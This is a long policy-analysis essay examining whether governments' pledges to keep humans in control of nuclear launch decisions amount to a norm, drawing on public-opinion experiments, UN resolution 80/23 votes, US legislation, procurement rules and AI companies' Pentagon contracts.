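*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether the American public treats nuclear weapons as forbidden whatever the benefit, and found that few respondents did. Respondents read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's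 chance varied. When the two were equally likely to work, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear option. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 per cent, nearly 40 per cent did, and at 45 per cent just over half did. Many of those who still opposed nuclear use worried that other countries would follow the precedent.

One objection is that in the story a nuclear strike was no deadlier than a conventional one, which removes much of what people find repellent about it. Sagan and Valentino addressed this in a 2017 study of an imaginary war with Iran. Almost 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city, if it spared the United States an invasion with heavy casualties. A better objection is that the public doesn't give launch orders. Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of Cold War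 games in which American officials and experts played out crises, and reported in 2018 that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The experiments weaken one part of Tannenwald's explanation, that voters' revulsion restrains presidents, but they provide less evidence about restraint among officials.

Researchers could test human control in the same way. They could tell respondents that duty officers correctly identify 90 per cent of false alarms, then describe a computer that identifies 70, 90 or 99 per cent. If respondents wanted to remove the officer as soon as the computer did better, that would suggest they support human control because they think it is more reliable, and better machines would weaken that support. If they wanted a human regardless, that would look more like a taboo. Pranay Vaddi's argument that nuclear use is a political decision suggests a taboo, at least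 for the final order.

### How far the sentence has spread

In 2024, the REAIM Blueprint repeated, almost unchanged, the clause that three governments wrote in 2022, and 61 countries supported it. That is 32 per cent of the UN's 193 members, close to the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink would begin to look for a norm cascade.

Most of the 61 states that supported the Blueprint have no nuclear weapons, so the total overstates the strength of the norm. Their support puts some pressure on the nuclear powers, but they promised not to do something they couldn't do anyway. The norm can't achieve its purpose without the nine states that could automate a launch, and four of those supported the Blueprint.

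The nuclear-armed states that made statements later don't look much like part of a norm cascade, in which governments join because they want to belong. Such governments would normally adopt the group's wording, but China, India and Russia each used their own. China negotiated for more than a year and accepted narrower wording. Russia described the role that human judgement plays, which is closer to a report on current practice than to a rule.

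India has gone a little further. In February 2026 its foreign secretary said only that India's own nuclear decisions "will remain" under human control. On 19 October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that his country supports the principle that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle applies to every state, and others can cite it against India if India departs from it. Britain did something similar in 2022, when it urged other nuclear states to follow its example. Still, supporting the principle has not required India to give up anything visible from outside, and the government may have made both statements because they were convenient.

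The American record is the best evidence that the pledge has outlasted the officials who made it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, so his administration did not generally preserve its predecessor's AI policies. Yet it restated the nuclear pledge in its national report of May 2026, even though few people would have noticed if it had left the pledge out.

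A norm would explain why the later administration restated the pledge, but so would shared interests, if neither administration wanted to automate launch. Congress had also passed a statute that made it a little harder to say nothing, and the restated pledge was slightly less explicit than the original. The episode does show that administrations of both parties have been willing to make the pledge, which matters in a country where many international commitments last only until the next election.

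### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common duty. In July it began consultations on a draft resolution for the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and resolutions are generally not legally binding. The First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, approved the draft at the end of October. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

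In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should make clear that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also asks these states to tell relevant forums how they are carrying out the policies, though only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In the third paragraph, it stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on the following year's agenda.

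The preamble quotes some of the nuclear powers' own words. It takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima, urges other states to make similar declarations, and cites the broader phrase from 2022. It credits that phrase only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had signed the same paper. The reason is unclear. Mexico may have thought one American promise was enough, or the United States may not have wanted the broader one attributed to it.

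Mexico used something close to Schimmelfennig's mechanism when it quoted four governments' promises in front of the whole UN membership and invited those governments to vote for the principle. Three voted no and the fourth abstained. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

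On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a companion resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged further discussions in Geneva. The two votes are worth comparing because they took place in the same forum on the same day but concerned different subjects.

| State | First human-control pledge | Resolution 80/23, on nuclear command | Companion resolution, on military AI |
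|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| France | 2022 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| China | 2024 | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Pakistan | 2024 | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| India | 2026 | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Russia | 2026 | Against | Against |
| Israel | None | Against | Against |
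| North Korea | None | Against | Against |

### Control, scope or forum

In the known explanations of these votes, no state argued that machines should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons. Russia gave its reasons the day before the committee vote, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that separating nuclear AI from the wider question of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such a sensitive discussion. He also called the draft premature because governments hadn't agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

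After the vote, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarizes the three governments' objection as a complaint that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3. Mennesson and Harjani say China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan objected that the draft ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. Israel and North Korea spoke in the debate before the vote, but only about other resolutions.

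Complaints about balance, even if sincere, can't explain the Western votes on their own, because other governments made the same complaints and voted differently. Australia regretted that the draft said too little about AI's opportunities but supported it anyway, calling it a signal of demand for human control over nuclear use. Japan had much the same concern and abstained, as the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records. Switzerland also voted yes, although it wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and thought the text neglected what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons.

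Opposition to the UN as a forum is a good explanation for the US vote. In 2024, under Biden, the United States voted for a resolution similar to the companion text, which it opposed in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The Trump administration kept the national pledge but turned against UN discussions that its predecessor had supported. It doesn't seem to regard the pledge as a duty that other countries may supervise.

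This explanation doesn't work for Britain and France, which did not oppose the companion resolution in the same forum. They probably didn't object to the disarmament language either, since they said in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) with the United States that they shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The remaining explanation is that they objected to the nuclear content of the text.

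The resolution's scope partly explains the votes. It goes well beyond the Lima sentence because it covers whole systems, including the sensors and networks that feed a decision. A government that wants AI in early warning might reasonably worry about a demand for "oversight" of every component. China's abstention is consistent with its earlier avoidance of the Blueprint's broad clause. But Britain and France had already made the broader promise in 2022, and if they meant it in full, the resolution added little to it. Their votes suggest either that they read their own words more narrowly than an outsider would, or that they disliked how the Assembly wanted to use those words.

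The text gives the second possibility a good deal of support. A government can decide for itself what its own national statement means. The Assembly, by contrast, wanted states to put human control into practice, describe the arrangements and develop common understandings of them with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These requests were soft, and Mexico stressed that the draft created no new process and had no budgetary implications. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. If they had objected only to a few phrases, the concessions might have won over at least one of them.

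The nuclear powers rejected an obligation to answer to other states for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they probably did not reject human control itself. This distinction does little to support the claim that a norm exists, because a norm is a standard that others are entitled to invoke.

Mennesson and Harjani are more hopeful. They argue that the opposition shows even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, because states wouldn't guard against a text that had no effect. This is plausible, and China's choice between the Blueprint and the Lima sentence could be read the same way. But nuclear powers that vote against a standard because they fear it might later become binding have not yet accepted it.

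The explanations are also weak evidence of a norm. Several of these governments justified their votes, as governments do when they depart from a norm they feel bound by, but delegations at the UN explain their votes on almost everything. In the same debates they explained their votes on test bans, nuclear-free zones and the languages of official documents.

### After the vote

Two nuclear-armed states made their first clear statements on human control within about six months of the resolution. India did so in February 2026, and Russia in its report to that spring's NPT review conference. The Assembly had urged this kind of step, asking states to publish a policy and inform a relevant forum. Russia made its statement even though its delegate had recently dismissed declarations on this subject as speculative until everyone agreed on definitions, which had not happened.

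These statements may be a small sign of pressure from the resolution, since a government can oppose a resolution and still not want to be the only one without a stated position. But Russia was due to report to the conference anyway, and its wording was vague enough to describe almost any command system. India never gave the resolution as its reason. If either state had been responding to the vote, it would probably have adopted some of the resolution's language, but neither sentence mentions oversight or rules out systems that start decisions autonomously.

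The two multilateral meetings of early 2026 did not strengthen the standard. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the REAIM summit in Spain that February endorsed the closing document, and that the United States and China did not. The Blueprint had won 61 supporters, including the United States. Some of the decline reflects a change in the American attitude towards AI rules in general. The new document also had no nuclear clause, so states that refused it weren't refusing to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. But this meant that the forum had dropped the 2022 wording, after expanding its support from three states to 61.

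The NPT review conference could have strengthened the commitment to human control, because its members adopt final documents by consensus and then cite them for decades. It ended in May without a final document, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the American, French and Russian statements remained separate national reports. The failure does not show that any state opposed human control, because these conferences often collapse over unrelated disputes. In 2022, for example, Russia blocked agreement over language about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied.

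Later votes at the UN could help show why governments voted as they did in the first one. If the sponsors added a paragraph on the benefits of AI in early warning and the same governments still voted no, their complaint that the first text was unbalanced would look like a pretext. If the sponsors limited the demand to the launch decision and China and India then voted yes, the first text's wider scope would better explain why they had abstained.

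### What a strong norm would look like

The norm against chemical weapons shows how governments behave when a standard has force. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the Syrian government denied responsibility and Russia blamed the rebels. Neither argued that Syria had been entitled to use sarin, evidently because they expected that argument to fail.

Automated retaliation has so far provoked nothing similar. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, reminded Trump on social media of the dangers of "Dead Hand", or Perimeter. Medvedev evidently thought such a system was worth boasting about. Trump called his statements highly provocative and said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. He objected to the threat but did not accuse Russia of doing something no responsible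 nuclear power should do. Russia had made no human-control pledge then, but a strong norm would have applied to it anyway. North Korea's law on automatic nuclear strikes and Israel's silence have likewise brought them few consequences that can be traced to a standard of human control.

Strong norms also acquire a fairly settled meaning. Governments argue about borderline cases of chemical weapons, such as tear gas, but they agree that sarin is one. They have not agreed on whether human control fails when a computer assesses an attack and an officer has ten seconds to confirm the assessment. Until they agree, a state accused of a breach can reply that it defines human control differently, as Russia has already suggested it would.

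What officials take for granted may protect human control better than anything they have announced. When Pentagon officials asked in 2021 why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions, they sounded like people in Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage of a norm, who can barely imagine the alternative. This was before the first pledge, so if their attitude was a norm, the pledges recorded an existing one. It may instead have been a judgement that the technology wasn't good enough, which could fade as the technology improves.

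The most convincing sign that the pledges have become a norm would be a leader who wanted to automate control of nuclear weapons but felt unable to, as Eisenhower and Dulles felt unable to use atomic weapons. No such complaint about a human-control pledge has become public. One could still be secret, because the oldest of these pledges dates from 2022, and the minutes of the 1953 meeting where Eisenhower and Dulles discussed their problem stayed secret for many years.

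## Whether the pledges bind officials, engineers and suppliers

A leader who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would need officers to write the requirement, engineers to build the software, and other officials to test and fund it. Defenders of the human-control pledges argue that a public promise gives all these people grounds to refuse. This kind of enforcement doesn't depend on verification by a rival, because the people who write and test the code see it even if foreign inspectors never do.

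Few officials would defy a superior over personal misgivings alone, but objecting is safer for an official who can cite the president's own published policy. The superior can still overrule the objection, but may have to do so in writing and explain it later to a congressional committee. In the earlier model, the resulting delays, disputes and leaks add to *c*, the cost of breaking the pledge, so subordinates help to constrain the leader.

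### From a promise to a purchase

Most people who build military systems work from requirements, contracts and test plans, so a pledge has to be written into those documents before it can help anyone refuse work that would break it. Suppose the US Air Force wants to buy warning-fusion software, which merges satellite and radar data into a single estimate of the likelihood that an attack is under way. Duty officers need three minutes to compare the sources, but the Air Force wants an answer in thirty seconds.

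The military first writes the promise into doctrine, its general guidance on how it operates. In its 2022 posture review, the Pentagon already promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions. An officer could object that estimating the likelihood of an attack is such an action, so a person must do or approve it. Objecting is easiest at this stage because nobody has yet signed a contract or promised a delivery date.

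Next comes a directive, a standing order that specifies who must comply and who may grant exceptions. Without one, the officer can only argue about what a policy paper means, and superiors can interpret it differently.

The system requirement probably matters most, because engineers build what it specifies. "Keep a human in the loop" is too vague to build from. A strict requirement might make the tool withhold each estimate until an officer has examined the underlying radar tracks and approved it, while a loose one might specify only a confirmation button. Officials could defend either as human control, but only the strict version protects the kind of judgement that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983.

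Once the requirement is part of a contract, the government can refuse a tool delivered without the hold. But it can also waive the clause, and many defence contracts let it order changes within the general scope of the work without the supplier's consent, provided it pays for them. An ordinary contract therefore binds the company to the government's current policy but does little to bind the government.

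Testers check the finished tool against the requirement. Suppose they run 20 simulated false alarms, and officers wrongly confirm 17. The tool passes if the requirement is that an officer must confirm each estimate before it goes out, but it fails if officers have to catch at least 18 false alarms, because they caught only three.

The last step is to budget for the people who perform the check. Staffing a single post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and people need leave and training. A budget office could later remove the check by cutting the posts, without anyone changing the code. The pledge would give legislators who knew about it a reason to question the cut.

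The way the United States buys nuclear command systems makes refusals less reliable. Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, that responsibility for modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) remains divided among several organizations. More people could therefore object, but each may see only a component that looks harmless.

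The tool may not count as nuclear when the government buys it. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes for the Arms Control Association that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a huge number of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. If an intelligence agency bought the fusion software to track conventional missiles and connected it to NC3 two years later, perhaps nobody would have raised the pledge during the purchase. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because leaders might otherwise not know that it had shaped what they read.

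### What Congress has enacted

The United States has published much more about its rules than other nuclear powers have. The main law is section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual act in which Congress sets military policy. Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Congress said AI might do this by affecting how weapons function or how the military validates messages from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

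Section 1638 is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the execution of a decision but not the information used to make it. Congress also described AI in that section as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, so supporters of the fusion tool could plausibly quote it in the tool's favour.

The provision is also weak as law. Its heading calls it a "Sense of Congress", and its central declaration begins "It is the policy of the United States that". Congress used the word "should", assigned no official to carry out the policy, and attached no penalty, reporting duty or limit on spending. American courts generally treat such declarations as aids to interpreting other provisions, not as enforceable commands. In 1999, for example, Congress made it US policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as technologically possible. President Clinton signed the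 law but declined to authorize deployment the following year because he wasn't confident enough in the technology.

An administration that defied section 1638 would therefore anger legislators, but probably no one could sue it successfully. Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, overstates its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by claiming that it ensures human control over the final authorization. Still, an official who objects can now cite Congress as well as the president, and a new president can't repeal the statute alone.

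A ban on spending would bind officials much more strongly than a statement of principle, because an official who knowingly spends money that Congress has barred risks discipline or even prosecution. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed such a ban in April 2023. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) recommends their approach because it would keep federal money out of fully autonomous NC3 systems. Congress did not enact the ban, but Encode names both men among the legislators who championed section 1638.

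When Markey and Lieu introduced their bill, they quoted the 2022 posture review and presented the bill as a way to turn existing Pentagon policy into law. Their use of the review is some of the best public evidence that a pledge has helped produce a rule. The Pentagon could hardly object in public to a ban on something it had just promised not to do. Schimmelfennig described the same pressure among European governments, though in the American case it came from the government's own legislature.

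The next authorization act, which Trump signed in December 2025, did less on this subject. LawAI, a legal research group, highlights its provisions for a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The act also covers AI research at the agency that maintains American warheads. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, the agency may support outside national security projects if they pay their full costs and don't interfere with its nuclear work. These provisions might affect how the government builds and tests a warning tool, but they don't specify what a human has to do before a nuclear launch.

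In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. The rule would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this language from a bill by two senior Democrats. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made that month, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

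The draft would also require the autonomous and AI systems it covers to let people intervene, have manual fail-safes, and record the data and logic used to choose targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that they work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the same bill orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, so the committee was not trying to slow military AI in general.

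The ban had not become law by mid-November. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, records that on 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain because Congress still had to negotiate a final version while Democrats prepared to take control of both chambers.

The table shows how the four texts apply to different versions of the warning-fusion tool. The 2022 column uses the joint paper's wording, and several entries are matters of interpretation.

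| Version of the tool | Joint paper, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 | Section 1638, 2024 | Senate committee draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer examines the data before releasing the estimate | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An officer has ten seconds to press a confirmation button | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The estimate goes to the president without an officer's review | Probably ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
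| A high estimate triggers a launch order | Ruled out | Ruled out | Against stated policy, but with no penalty | Prohibited, if Congress enacts it |

### Orders inside the executive branch

The Biden administration issued its most explicit rule in October 2024, in a framework on AI for the national security agencies. The rule prohibited them from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. It nearly repeated the posture review's wording, but as an instruction to agencies. An official reviewing the fusion tool could have cited the rule to object to the version that sends its estimate straight to the president.

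It is doubtful whether the framework still applies. It came out of a process that Biden began with his executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Three days later Trump told officials to review the actions taken under that order. Neither step cancelled the framework by name, but an official who wanted to rely on it would first have to establish whether it was still in force.

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase about human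 judgement has never been clearly defined. The directive applies to weapons, so the managers of a tool that combines warning data could argue that it doesn't cover their tool.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without Congress, and may soon do so. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the directive was keeping pace with a group that develops autonomous weapons and whose budget the Pentagon wanted to raise from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, and he expected policy to change more often. A looser directive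 would give officials fewer grounds for objecting to automation in systems close to NC3, though Michael wasn't proposing to automate nuclear launch.

US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, has repeated the pledge while planning to use more AI. In written testimony in March 2025, which Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton asked for data scientists and described opportunities to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture". He then repeated in full the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human in the loop, two months after Trump took office. He did not name any use of AI that the command had rejected because of that promise.

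American diplomats had less success carrying the wording into new texts. The State Department's original draft of a declaration on responsible military AI listed human control over nuclear decisions as a best practice. Shanahan notes that the published version, meant for many governments to endorse, doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Britain, France, Russia and China

Britain has published general rules for military AI that apply to suppliers indirectly, through the teams that buy from them. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that implements the ethical principles announced alongside the ministry's 2022 strategy. Teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life, and named senior officers are responsible for this. A British engineer could cite the directive to reject an unreliable warning tool, but on grounds of safety and accountability,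 which would apply even if ministers had never made a nuclear pledge.

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to work for an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government has kept to its narrower, less specific promise of "human political control", which is hard to turn into a software requirement.

France's rule about who gives a nuclear order is decades older than the pledge. Under a 1996 decree, later absorbed into the defence code, the chief of the defence staff carries out a nuclear order given by the president. This rule has more legal force than the 2022 working paper, but it concerns the order and would not stop a machine from assessing the attack.

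Both the 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's published nuclear doctrine likewise leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Russia's 2026 statement on human judgement added no known instruction for the designers of its command systems, and outsiders can't tell what those designers are required to do about Perimeter.

China discloses even less. Saalman finds that most information about the structure of its NC3 still comes from secondary sources. The Chinese government promised human control over "all relevant weapons systems" in a white paper that also described its efforts to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. The white paper doesn't specify what human control requires of the engineers working on these improvements, though a classified rule may.

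In Russia and China, legislators, courts and journalists also have little power to protect an official who objects. A pledge could still matter if the leadership turned it into an order, but the official would then be obeying the leadership, which could withdraw the order. This seriously limits the defenders' argument, which works best in countries where officials can safely refuse.

### What AI companies have insisted on

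A company can bind a government more tightly by selling its product only with limits on how the government uses it. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for work on advanced AI. Six months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would remove restrictions that suppliers had added beyond those in law.

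Anthropic would not accept this without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier set the terms. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

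The negotiators discussed nuclear weapons mainly as a threat to defend against. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had asked whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official described Amodei's answer as an offer to discuss it if the need arose. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

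OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published part of it. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but it may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. The decision to launch nuclear weapons is one of these as long as American policy requires a human to make it. The clause could therefore make a policy that no court would enforce part of a contract.

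How much protection this provides depends on whether later policy changes affect the contract. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later revision wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. The published text cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Michael wants to update. It is less clear whether the clause on other high-stakes decisions is also tied to the policy in force at signing. If it isn't, the Pentagon could narrow the clause by changing its own policy.

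OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved, which would help it notice a forbidden use. But NC3 has to keep working after an attack cuts its outside connections, so a model built into it would probably run on government computers that the supplier could not monitor or switch off.

The companies, not the Pentagon, pressed for these limits, and the published terms rely on the directive and other law and do not cite the nuclear pledge. Engineers have also refused military work when they had no pledge to cite. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire.

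The dispute weakens the argument that the nuclear pledges mean little because they forbid only what governments have no plans to do. The Pentagon said it had no plans for the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, yet it gave up a major supplier rather than put that in the contract. A government can therefore resist a written promise even when it says the promise forbids nothing it intends to do. It may want to stay free to change its plans, or it may object to who is asking. The nuclear pledges met no such resistance inside the Pentagon, perhaps because they left the government to interpret its own words.

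### What the dates show

The first pledge in the current series dates from June 2022, and the United States joined that August. Some of the strongest safeguards were already in place, so the pledges can't have caused them.

American nuclear forces have long followed what officers call the always/never rule. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Hays describes the system of safety, security and control built around this rule as nuclear surety. It includes two-person procedures and special certification of nuclear equipment. The Air Force also had safety criteria for nuclear weapon software decades before the pledges. If an engineer rejected the version of the fusion tool that triggers a launch, these rules would be enough to explain the decision.

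Attitudes toward AI were also cautious before 2022. In 2019, Shanahan, who then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said publicly that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to adopt AI.

| Rule or contract | Date | Could it be an effect of the pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear surety rules | Cold War | No |
| French decree on nuclear orders | 1996 | No |
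| Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised in January 2023 | Not its central requirement of human judgement |
| Markey–Lieu funding ban (not enacted) | April 2023 | Yes; its sponsors quoted the posture review |
| US national security framework on AI | October 2024 | Yes; it repeated the posture review's wording |
| British directive JSP 936 | November 2024 | Possibly, but it covers military AI in general |
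| Section 1638 | December 2024 | In part |
| OpenAI's published contract terms | February 2026 | Only indirectly, through department policy |
| Senate committee's launch ban (not enacted by mid-November) | June 2026 | In part, as it revives the aim of the 2023 bill |

The fact that section 1638 came after the pledge doesn't show that the pledge caused it, either. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section to the position Biden and Xi had taken in Lima, and the House passed the final bill only 25 days after they met, going by the date in K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). But Markey and Lieu had been pursuing a similar aim since 2023, so the idea can't have come from Lima. The posture review is a more likely influence, but even that may not have been essential, because the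 official commission of 2021 had already recommended such a policy, and Encode's coalition of former officials and researchers lobbied for the provision.

It is easier to believe that one document influenced another when the later one repeats its distinctive wording. The phrase about "informing and executing" decisions passed from the 2022 texts into the October 2024 framework and Cotton's testimony. The pledge therefore reached at least the first two steps of the imagined purchase, which are doctrine and a directive. There is much less public evidence that it reached the later steps, where officials decide what a system will do and what they will pay for.

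The strongest evidence that the pledge binds these groups would be a requirement that officials rejected, or a design that engineers changed, because of it. No such case is publicly known, though one could exist in classified files. There may also have been few occasions to apply the pledge, since officials can cite it against a purchase only if someone has proposed one. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on securing NC3 against cyberattack continues.

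Congress could make such cases easier to find by requiring the Pentagon to report, in classified form if necessary, each nuclear proposal that it refused or redesigned under its human-control policy. The reports would also show officials who were considering an objection whether earlier ones had succeeded. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, but it would cover systems that the Pentagon built or tested and omit proposals that an official stopped on paper.

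## Whether the pledges open talks between rivals

Defenders of the human-control pledges also value them as a way to get rivals talking. When two leaders agree on a pledge, their officials gain a first agenda item, wording that both sides have accepted, and permission to meet about the subject. They argue that officials can then work towards practical measures, such as warning each other about accidents or listing the steps that a person must carry out before a launch.

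A meeting doesn't constrain a state by itself, but officials could use one to describe their launch procedures. That might reassure a rival that was considering automation, and in the stag-hunt case the reassurance would make automation less attractive to both sides. Officials might also agree on what counts as a breach, which would make a breach harder to excuse. Either result would require far more detail than a one-sentence pledge provides.

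### What the Lima sentence was

Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official under Biden, told ChinaTalk of the Lima sentence, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." But the same sentence appeared in both governments' readouts, the summaries they publish after a meeting, and he takes this as evidence that the two countries share an intent. He counts that as a win by the standards of US–China arms control diplomacy.

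The matching readouts record only that Biden and Xi both said humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The two leaders didn't set up a working group on nuclear command or fix a date for officials to discuss it. An agreement might have let either government ask the other how it was carrying out its side.

Approval from the top leadership may still matter a good deal in China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States in a crisis until the top leadership has decided how to respond. If officials are as cautious in ordinary diplomacy, few would raise nuclear command with an American unless they could point to something Xi had said.

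### Talks before and after Lima

The two governments had already talked about AI before they agreed on the sentence in Lima. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and neither side announced concrete results. That month, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge on nuclear decisions.

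Arms control consultations went worse. Officials held one round in Washington in November 2023, and China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet that September, China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Defenders hope a pledge will lead to practical measures like this, but China took this one two months before the Lima pledge, while the formal talks were suspended.

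Little followed the Lima sentence in public for a long time. Biden left office two months after Lima, and as late as July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on applying the principle.

The next detailed proposals on military AI came from outside government. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published them in September 2026. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The Straits Times reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions.

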